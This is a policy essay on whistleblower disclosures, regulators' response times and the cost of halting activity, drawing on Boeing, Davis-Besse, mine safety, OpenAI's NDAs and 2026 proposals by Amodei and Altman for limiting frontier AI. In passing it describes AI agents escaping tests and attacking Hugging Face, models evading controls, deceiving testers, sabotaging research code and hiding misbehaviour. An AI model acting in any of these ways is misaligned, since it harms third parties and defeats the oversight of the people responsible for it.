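### Boeing: a warning that stayed inside the company

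Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing builds its 737, emailed the head of the 737 programme on 9 June 2018 to say that workers were tired, parts were arriving late and mistakes were increasing. He recommended stopping the production line until the factory had caught up, and wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He repeated the request in person in July, but Boeing kept the line running. By his account, when he said that the armed forces would have stopped for less, the programme head replied that the armed forces weren't a profit-making organisation.

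A new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October, 142 days after Pierson's email, and killed 189 people. Pierson, who had retired by then, wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and to its board in February. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. He took his concerns to the FAA, which regulates aviation, and to other authorities only after that second crash.

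An earlier report to the FAA probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes. Investigators traced both mainly to software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Halting production wouldn't have changed the software on aircraft already in service. Pierson believes that production defects contributed, and Ethiopia's investigators partly agreed about the second crash, but American and French investigators did not.

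His case is still useful because the two recipients had very different interests. Boeing's managers understood his warning and could have stopped the line immediately, but they had orders to fill. The FAA had no sales at stake and could restrict production, but it didn't know about his warning. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, the FAA used that power and refused to let Boeing increase 737 production.

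The FAA doesn't always act on what it knows. In December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

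### Davis-Besse: a shutdown order that nobody sent

The Davis-Besse case began with inspections at other nuclear plants, not with an insider's report. In 2001, those inspections revealed cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. On 3 August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors what they had done to look for such cracks. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their lids by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

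In November, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. They had the legal power to issue it, but at the end of the month they agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February. After it shut down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The lining held, so no radiation escaped, but later tests suggested it could have burst after two to 13 more months of operation.

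The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, and that the agency seemed to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said that staff had weighed the risk of cracks on technical grounds. This defence is partly fair, because the staff were worried about cracked tubes and didn't know about the hole. The agency also negotiated an earlier shutdown than the company wanted.

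An insider could have made a large difference at Davis-Besse. Workers had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid in April 2000, a sign that the steel was corroding. FirstEnergy's letters to the NRC in late 2001 were much more reassuring. If someone at the plant had sent the photographs to the NRC staff drafting the order, they would have had evidence of actual damage there instead of a probability based on other reactors.

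### The dates side by side

| Case | Insider warns the company | Insider warns the regulator | Regulator's first step | Activity stops or shrinks | Harm before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC#1 mine | Not known | 14 August 2021, morning (anonymous tip) | Inspectors confirm the fire that day | Evacuation order that afternoon | Miners near a fire for up to three shifts, as alleged |
| Theranos | Spring 2014 | 19 September 2015 (Cheung) | Inspection on 22 September 2015 | Sanctions on 7 July 2016; laboratories close in October | Nearly three years of unreliable tests |
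| Ranbaxy | October 2004 | August 2005 | Inspection in February 2006 | Import ban on 16 September 2008 | Years of sales of drugs with false test records |
| Boeing 737 | 9 June 2018 | After 10 March 2019 | None before the crashes on Pierson's warning | Grounding on 13 March 2019, for other reasons | 346 deaths |
| Davis-Besse | No insider's report started the case | None | Questions to operators on 3 August 2001 | Agreed shutdown on 16 February 2002 | A severely weakened reactor lid, but no radiation release |

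Outside mining, the table has no clear case in which regulators prevented harm completely. They stopped the misconduct at Theranos and Ranbaxy only after it had gone on for years.

### The warnings that nobody writes about

These cases are a poor guide to how often warnings work. Theranos and Boeing are famous because something went badly wrong, and official inquiries then published emails and dates that would otherwise have stayed private. If Boeing had paused its production line in June 2018 and found loose wiring, Pierson's email would probably not have become public.

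Davis-Besse nearly went unnoticed too. If the NRC had shut the plant in December 2001, workers would have found the hole a few weeks earlier, and few people would remember the dispute over the shutdown date. When a regulator acts in time, its decision also looks less necessary, because nobody can observe the accident that didn't happen.

The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because journalists and lawyers tell the stories of whistleblowers who turned out to be right. They have less reason to write about an employee whose mistaken report shut a safe factory for a week, so the cases understate the cost of false alarms.

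Mine safety complaints partly avoid this problem. The 2016 audit covered all 165 imminent-danger complaints that MSHA had logged over about three years, regardless of their outcome. But the auditors measured how quickly MSHA responded and didn't estimate how many deaths the complaints prevented.

National accident figures can't show whether the complaints prevented deaths. If one in 500 of the 2,249 complaints in 2024 had prevented a death (an invented rate), the programme would have saved between four and five lives that year, a large benefit for its size. But 28 miners died at work in 2015, and chance alone typically moves a yearly total of that size up or down by about five, so nobody could see the effect in a single year's count.

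The rate of fatal injuries in mines fell by more than half between fiscal years 2010 and 2025, but "elevated enforcement actions" also fell, by 71%. Better equipment, less coal mining or safer management could explain the drop in the fatality rate, and safer mines could explain part of the drop in enforcement. These figures don't show what effect miners' complaints had.

Better records would help, but MSHA says it doesn't intend to publish results from its complaint programme. In January 2026 it also stopped publishing data on its targeted inspections of repeat violators, according to *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data* (DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey, 2026). An AI regulator that kept its successes confidential, perhaps for good reasons, would leave the public with the same one-sided record.

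### Which of these conditions exist for AI?

In the cases where a warning helped, the regulator could check the claim itself and stop the activity without first winning a lawsuit. The activity was also still going on, so stopping it prevented some harm. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and some are more likely to become known than others.

| Condition | Where it mattered | AI in the United States | AI in the European Union |
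|---|---|---|---|
| An official has to examine the insider's report | Present in mines | No duty to investigate by a set date | No evaluation required after an insider's report |
| The regulator can inspect without relying on the company's account | Present in mines and at Theranos; weak at Ranbaxy | Mostly voluntary access | Legal power to test models on the market |
| It can stop the activity without going to court first | Present in all five cases | Export controls, which cover foreign access | Yes, but companies could challenge interim measures |
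| It can act on a danger before proving a violation | Clearest in mines | Possible under export controls | Interim measures need an apparent infringement |
| Stopping still helps after the harm has begun | Theranos and Ranbaxy | True of a missing filter, but not of stolen weights | The same |

The European Union meets more of these conditions than the United States, at least formally. The Commission has powers similar to those CMS used against Theranos, but by late November it had publicly used only its power to ask questions. California's Attorney General has no authority comparable to a mine inspector's power to clear the area.

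The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 was the closest AI has come to a mine withdrawal order. But mine inspectors work from decades of experience with gas, dust and unstable roofs, and can usually see or measure the hazard. The officials who suspended Fable 5 had no agreed scale for judging the hazard it posed.

That puts AI regulators in a position closer to that of the NRC's staff in November 2001, who had to use a probability to decide whether to close a plant they couldn't see inside. An insider with the AI equivalent of the Davis-Besse photographs, such as logs of a model evading its controls, would help them most. Regulators would still have to decide how much proof to demand before using a power that could cost the company a lot of money.

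## Can a disclosure that comes too late for one harm prevent the next?

In 1969, about a year after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, Congress gave coal miners the right to an immediate inspection. The law came too late for those men, but other miners have used the right ever since. If a late disclosure leads to a similar change, holding people accountable for one harm can also prevent others.

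A late disclosure can still prevent later harm if the company repairs the fault, or behaves more carefully after a regulator punishes it. Other companies may learn from the case, and legislators may rewrite the rules, as they did after Farmington. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly on accounting fraud and workplace injuries, but several of the best-known studies measure fines or bookkeeping rather than harm.

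### When the company repairs the fault

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports that people, mostly employees, made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits, and fewer and smaller government fines. A busy hotline may therefore mean that managers hear about problems while they are still easy to fix, rather than that the company has more problems.

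In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave figures for an earlier version of the study. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) higher than another's had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

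The reports may not have caused the difference, because managers who encourage staff to report problems may run a more careful company in other ways. A company can also cause harm without being sued, for instance if its victims never learn who was responsible. About 8% of the reports, or roughly 160,000, concerned workplace safety, but the study measured fines and lawsuits, not injuries.

### When a regulator steps in

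Whistleblowers seem to help regulators win larger penalties. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement cases over false financial statements with and without a whistleblower, drawing partly on 934 allegations that employees had filed with OSHA, the workplace safety agency. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), the estimated penalty for a company was $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one, and the estimated prison sentence was 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without one. The researchers advised caution with these figures because the distribution is skewed.

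In 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases, the employee complained after the regulator's inquiry had begun. Most of these employees could therefore have strengthened a case but not started it. The researchers also left out allegations that led to no enforcement action, and couldn't see whether the authorities had used the information that OSHA received. They measured penalties, and a larger penalty doesn't prove that behavior improved afterwards.

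In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) compared 317 large listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010 (a sample described in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*) with similar companies that had no known complaint. The companies with complaints later had fewer accounting irregularities and took fewer risks with their taxes, and the effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

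Wilde thinks a complaint makes managers expect more attention from regulators. If he is right, even an employee's dispute over her job can improve the conduct she originally reported. But employees are probably more likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and companies often return to more normal behavior after an unusually bad year anyway. Comparing similar companies reduces this problem but may not remove it.

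The evidence from workplace inspections is better because researchers could count injuries. California's safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses that the agency hadn't chosen. The inspected businesses had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

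The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn the names, so they picked the comparison group themselves, matching businesses by industry, region and size. Because this was not quite a randomised trial, a Department of Labor review rated the evidence as "moderate". But Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later found a very similar effect in a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per workplace.

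Neither study tested inspections prompted by workers' reports. In testimony to Congress about the Californian study, Levine (2012) said that about half of American inspections followed complaints or accidents, and that his team hadn't examined those. Those inspections might do more good than random ones, because the inspector knows where to look. The 2023 study found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using statistical predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect. Insiders' reports might also help OSHA choose.

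### When other companies take note

In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to compare otherwise similar cases with and without publicity. One press release improved compliance at other facilities as much as 210 inspections would have, and their workers had fewer injuries. Other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association.

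Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so bad publicity about safety could influence them similarly. But a factory manager who reads about a neighbour's unguarded machine knows what to fix, while a developer may not know how to fix a model that deceives its testers.

Financial rewards for whistleblowers may also deter fraud at companies that nobody has reported. Berger and Lee studied more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced such rewards at the SEC. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that the likelihood of fraud fell by 12–22%, depending on the calculation. That likelihood is a score calculated from companies' accounts, since nobody can count undetected frauds.

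Publicity may lose some of its effect with repetition. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) describes how the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven caused a sudden flight of deposits from tax havens. Later leaks had a similar but smaller effect, perhaps because the most nervous customers had already left.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | Does it measure harm? |
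|---|---|---|---|
| Stubben and Welch | Over 1,000 companies with more or less active hotlines | Fewer lawsuits and fines | No, only legal consequences |
| Call and colleagues | Enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower | Higher penalties and longer sentences | No, only penalties |
| Wilde | 317 companies with complaints and similar ones without | Less misreporting for at least two years | No, only accounting and tax conduct |
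| Berger and Lee | Over 1,800 companies before and after the Dodd-Frank Act | 12–22% lower estimated likelihood of fraud | No, only a score based on accounts |
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected businesses and 409 similar ones | 9.4% fewer injuries | Yes |
| Johnson and colleagues | Workplaces in a partly random federal inspection programme | 9% fewer serious injuries | Yes |
| Johnson | Areas with and without a press release about a local employer | Better compliance and fewer injuries | Yes |

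None of these studies directly shows that late disclosures reduce physical harm, because those that count injuries are about inspections and press releases, and those about insiders' reports measure money or examine accounts. The inference is still reasonable, since whistleblowers help regulators build cases and some regulatory action prevents injuries, but the regulators and dangers differ from study to study.

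### OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about agreements that OpenAI had made employees sign. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, the agreements allegedly required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for whistleblowing. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers sent the SEC's chairman a follow-up letter on 1 July, which reached the press about two weeks later.

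OpenAI made its best-known change before the complaint. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported on the exit agreements that had put Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk. Within days, the company released former employees from their promise not to criticise it and said it wouldn't cancel their vested equity. The press and the former employees who spoke out deserve the credit for the change.

It is harder to tell who got the terms about federal authorities and rewards changed. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers' letter called the documents "prior NDAs" and mentioned efforts apparently already under way, so OpenAI may have been revising them before the SEC heard about them. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling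 reports to regulators. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. By then it was under pressure from the complaint, the senator and the press, and an outsider can't separate their effects.

The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post couldn't determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public since. The agency closes many matters without announcing anything, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it.

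The SEC didn't need proof that OpenAI's agreements had silenced anyone. In September 2024, it fined seven other companies between $19,500 and $1.39 million over similar terms. The SEC hadn't determined that any of them had enforced the terms or that any employee had kept quiet as a result, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange, but the SEC had already applied the rule to a private company in 2023.

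The agency later lost some interest in such cases, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). But in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker for making departing senior staff give up whistleblower rewards, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports. OpenAI's agreements allegedly contained much the same condition.

The publicity about OpenAI probably also helped bring about changes elsewhere. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had restricted criticism, and promised not to enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns. In 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would keep workers from signing away their right to report. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees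 from making protected disclosures, though the state's legislators had other reasons to act as well.

None of this made a model safer by itself, but it removed an obstacle for the next employee who wants to report a danger.

### When there is no second time

People can learn from a harm only if they survive it, and what they learn helps only if the next harm resembles the first. Suppose a fault would cause N equally serious harms if nobody corrected it. If the first harm leads to a disclosure, and the resulting correction prevents a share f of the remaining harms, the disclosure prevents f × (N − 1) harms.

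In the federal inspection study, inspections prevented 2.4 serious injuries per workplace over five years, or 9% of the total, so the average workplace would otherwise have had about 27. If the first injury at such a workplace led to a correction that prevented half of the remaining 26, 13 people would be spared. If the fault instead causes a single catastrophe, disclosure afterward prevents nothing, even if the correction is perfect, because no further harm would have occurred.

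Defenders of accountability can answer that the threat of punishment also prevents harm. Most of the employers who improved after OSHA's press releases hadn't appeared in one, so a developer might take more care for fear of what a court would do after a disaster. This is a good argument for moderate harms, but it weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would add $10,000 to the expected loss.

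If the catastrophe could also kill the company's managers, they already have a much stronger reason to avoid it than any fine would give them. Managers who take the risk anyway probably believe it is very small, so the threat of punishment afterward is unlikely to change their minds.

Developers and regulators can still learn from some irreversible events. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can protect its next model better. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would almost certainly lead to stricter laws, and those laws might prevent another. But if the first pandemic killed ten million people, the laws would come too late for them. And if people permanently lost control of an AI system, no regulator could apply the lesson.

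Even when the first harm is survivable and the next is very similar, people have to learn from the first quickly enough to prevent the next. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the same software and came 132 days apart. California took 126 days after the Hugging Face attack just to file its lawsuit.

### Small incidents as rehearsals

A catastrophe may follow a less serious event with the same cause. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where workers later found the hole in the reactor lid. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they realised their mistake in time, so it suffered no serious damage. In early 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor, urged colleagues to warn other plants with the same design.

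The company still hadn't sent that warning on 28 March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The incident at Davis-Besse had caused almost no harm, and it left 18 months to prevent what became the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant.

In the calculation, N should include every event with the same cause, though perhaps only the last will be a catastrophe. If the disclosures about the Hugging Face attack lead developers to build better test environments, those environments could one day contain a much more dangerous model.

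But small accidents and large ones can also have different causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing falls and cuts did little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. Similarly, a filter that stops an AI model from making sexual images of real people would not prevent the theft of the model's weights.

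Unlike a refinery, an AI model that is trained not to repeat a particular kind of misbehaviour may learn to hide it instead. If that happened, reported incidents would fall while the underlying fault remained, and the developer would no longer see the small failures that might have warned it of a large one.

A disclosure is more likely to prevent the next harm if it explains why the incident happened. If an employee reveals only that agents escaped from one test, this may lead to a fix for that test alone. If she also shows that the company had been running tests with its monitoring disconnected, the company or a regulator could correct that practice before the next model is ready, which could help even if that model would have failed in a different way.

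## What would let regulators act sooner, and what would it cost?

On the fastest European route, it would take 22 days from when the engineer noticed the missing filter until officials could order her company to stop. Legislators could shorten any of the steps in between. They could also give officials more time by making developers wait before training, using or releasing a model.

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for limiting frontier AI. The plans differ mainly over who would enforce the limits.

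### Two plans on the same day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to work safely, and outlines a federal law that would require them to.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the proposed rules. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. Officials could follow a defined procedure to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Independent evaluators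 would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.

The law would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

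Amodei had already asked for a blocking power in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as very slow. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would make developers answer to an agency that could act on test results. The framework's summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions blocking deployment but not training, so the power over training in the November outline looks like a substantial addition. No American authority clearly has that power now.

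In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

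OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain who would check that companies kept to the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. An engineer could use an agreed threshold to show her managers that they were breaking a rule, but the plan names nobody outside the industry who could make them stop if they ignored her.

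### Rivals, China and the officials with the switch

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's law would protect the largest developers. He argues that if only companies with large legal teams can follow the rules, those companies will write them and shut everyone else out. In October 2025, White House adviser David Sacks similarly accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger; even so, they could still write rules that suit them.

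The June framework would exempt most new companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The waiting period might help smaller rivals, because it would mostly delay the leading developers. Le Pogam's objection is stronger for the technical standards, because the largest developers know the most about testing frontier models and would probably have a large say in what counts as passing.

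He also complains that Amodei's long discussion of controlling AI never covers how to control the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic's June proposal did address this by limiting the blocking power to cases involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up those dangers, and by asking for guarantees against political favouritism, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). But those limits might not have prevented the contested suspension of Fable 5, because officials justified it by citing a cyber risk.

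President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies can be careful without China catching up. Chinese state media object to this approach. When Amodei first called for slower progress, in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

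Other critics want much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would have "teeth". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and that a company could meet a legal duty to assess risks without being candid about them.

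### Which delay each proposal would shorten

| Proposal | What it changes | Who supports it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and technical staff for the office that receives reports | Less time sorting reports | AI Whistleblower Initiative | Officials can meet a deadline with a letter and no test |
| Official access to unreleased models | Less time checking | Amodei | CCIA Europe fears for the models' security |
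| Evaluators inside companies | Less time noticing, reporting and checking | Amodei; OpenAI has made a voluntary commitment | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Risk assessments before training and internal use | An earlier start | Amodei | Mowshowitz thinks companies could game them |
| A wait of 60–90 days | More time before a model helps build its successors | Amodei | Trump fears that strict rules would slow the US |
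| Power to halt a model | Less time finding a legal basis for an order | Amodei; British MPs | Le Pogam fears unchecked officials |

A deadline for sorting reports would have to require a decision on each one. An office might have one working day to give a hazard report to someone with technical training, and two more to decide whether it is urgent. The engineer's timetable would stay about the same, because it was already based on someone reading the report quickly. But these deadlines would save almost four weeks compared with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ordinary route, where a review board can take 30 days to meet.

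Advance access to the company's unreleased models could save more time in her case. If testers already had it when her letter arrived, they could start on day 12 and might confirm the missing filter by day 14, so the order could follow on day 17 instead of day 22. The office's staff could test the model on the company's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft because the office wouldn't need its own copy of the weights.

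An evaluator inside the company might notice the gap without waiting for the engineer to write. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could hardly have made that estimate from public information.

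But METR was there by invitation, and Mowshowitz reports that developers haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A law would also have to let evaluators report urgent findings directly to an authority and protect them from retaliation, which SB 53 does only for employees.

Risk assessments before training would help with slow dangers, such as poor security for a model's weights. An insider could compare the company's assessment with what she saw at work, and an official would have a written claim to check. But a vague assessment would mostly add paperwork.

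The proposed waiting period wouldn't delay the engineer's release, because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones. Suppose instead that she discovered on the first day of the wait that the new model was sabotaging research code. With the delays of the fast European route, officials would act on day 22, eight days after Anthropic's 14-day wait had ended. A 60-day wait would make her report much more useful, because officials would act with more than five weeks left.

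A sixty-day wait would also be a long delay for developers. It is slightly longer than the average gap between OpenAI's recent releases. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model as substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can still do useful work while it waits. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

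### How much evidence should a halt require?

Suppose that halting a model for a week would cost its developer and customers $700 million (C). The model might cause harm worth H, with probability p, and the halt would avert a share r of that harm. On average, the halt averts p × r × H, so it is worth its cost when

p > C/(rH)

If the halt would avert half the harm (r = 0.5), the probability of harm needed to justify it depends heavily on the size of the harm.

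| Possible harm (H) | Harm the halt would avert if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | None is high enough |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 14% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 1.4% |

In the first row the formula gives 140%, so the halt would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is about the same $1 billion, so a risk can be legally catastrophic without justifying a halt this expensive. A cheaper measure might still make sense. If the company could block only biology questions for $20 million and avert the same share of the harm, a 4% probability of harm would be enough to justify it.

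A judge who asks whether harm is more likely than not requires a probability above 50% in every case. With these figures, that is the right threshold for a harm of $2.8 billion. For a harm of $100 billion, the judge would refuse to order a halt when the probability of harm was between 1.4% and 50%, even though the halt would be worth its cost. A statute could avoid this by requiring courts to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

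Most halts under such a rule would look like mistakes. If officials stopped 100 models that each had a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, about 98 would have been harmless. The 100 halts would cost $70 billion and avert $100 billion of harm on average, but the public would see about 98 companies lose money for no apparent reason. Officials would need strong political support to keep using the rule, and that support would probably fall with each false alarm.

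The formula also gives a judge no way to decide whose estimate to believe. In the earlier courtroom example, the two experts' estimates of 2% and 0.01% fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a harm of $100 billion.

To include deaths in the calculation, regulators have to give them a dollar value. At $13 million each, roughly the figure American transport officials use, 1,000 deaths count as $13 billion, and a probability of about 11% would justify the $700 million halt. Many people dislike putting a dollar value on lives, and the method doesn't work for human extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any halt, and nobody could train a frontier model. Casar and Sanders might accept something like that conclusion for superintelligent AI, but Amodei wouldn't.

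Waiting for stronger evidence can also raise the probability of harm needed to justify a halt, because less harm is left to avert. Suppose the $10 billion of harm would build up evenly over 100 days. A halt on day 10 could avert 90% of it, so a probability of about 8% would be enough. By day 80, a halt could avert only 20%, and the threshold would be 35%.

A wrongful halt can also do damage not counted in the $700 million. If one engineer's mistaken email led to a halt, her company might tell staff to put less in writing, and her colleagues might keep their doubts to themselves. The regulator would have worse evidence the next time. A halt could also let a less careful competitor take the lead. A justified halt might instead persuade other developers to check for the same fault.

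A team of 20 skilled specialist testers, at $500,000 each per year, would cost $10 million a year. Preventing a single mistaken halt that costs $700 million would save enough to fund the team for 70 years.

### Stop first, then hear the company

Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Rob Wiblin described it, would require officials to prove an imminent risk in court before a halt. This would protect companies well, but officials would have to prove the hardest part of their case at the start, when they know least.

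Legislators could instead authorize interim orders modeled on mine inspectors' withdrawal orders, with prompt review by a judge. A senior official could stop a named activity for 14 days if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger. The company could demand a hearing within three days. To extend the order, the agency would have to show the judge test results or evidence that the company had refused to allow a test. The agency would later have to publish its reasons, without identifying the source, so that outsiders could see whether it treated the President's friends and critics the same way.

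A short first stage also saves money. Suppose officials receive 100 reports, each about a different model, and five are correct. If halting a model costs $100 million a day, halting all 100 for a week would cost $70 billion. If officials instead halted each model for three days, tested it, and extended only the five justified halts to a full week, the total would be $32 billion. This assumes that three days are enough for a reliable test, which is plausible for a missing filter but not for a model that may be deceiving its testers.

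In the engineer's case, the order might cost almost nothing. Officials could issue it by day 15 and finish their tests by day 22, eight days before the planned release on day 30. The company could use that time to install the filter if it was missing, or release the model on schedule if the report was wrong. An early interim order costs much more when the company is already using or selling the model, because the losses begin immediately.

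The three-day hearing could expose the source, because the company would want to know why officials suspected it. The judge could read the report privately and give the company a summary, but the company would then find it harder to show that the report was wrong.

### When the danger takes only hours

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for about two and a half days. Even an office that read every report within a day and issued an interim order the next day would have acted too late to stop most of the attack. A waiting period wouldn't have stopped it either, because the agents were being tested, not used to build a new model.

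Evaluators inside the company could still help if they could watch tests live and had the authority to stop them. They would have to be on duty during the tests, and software would have to do most of the monitoring, since OpenAI's test involved many hundreds of agents.

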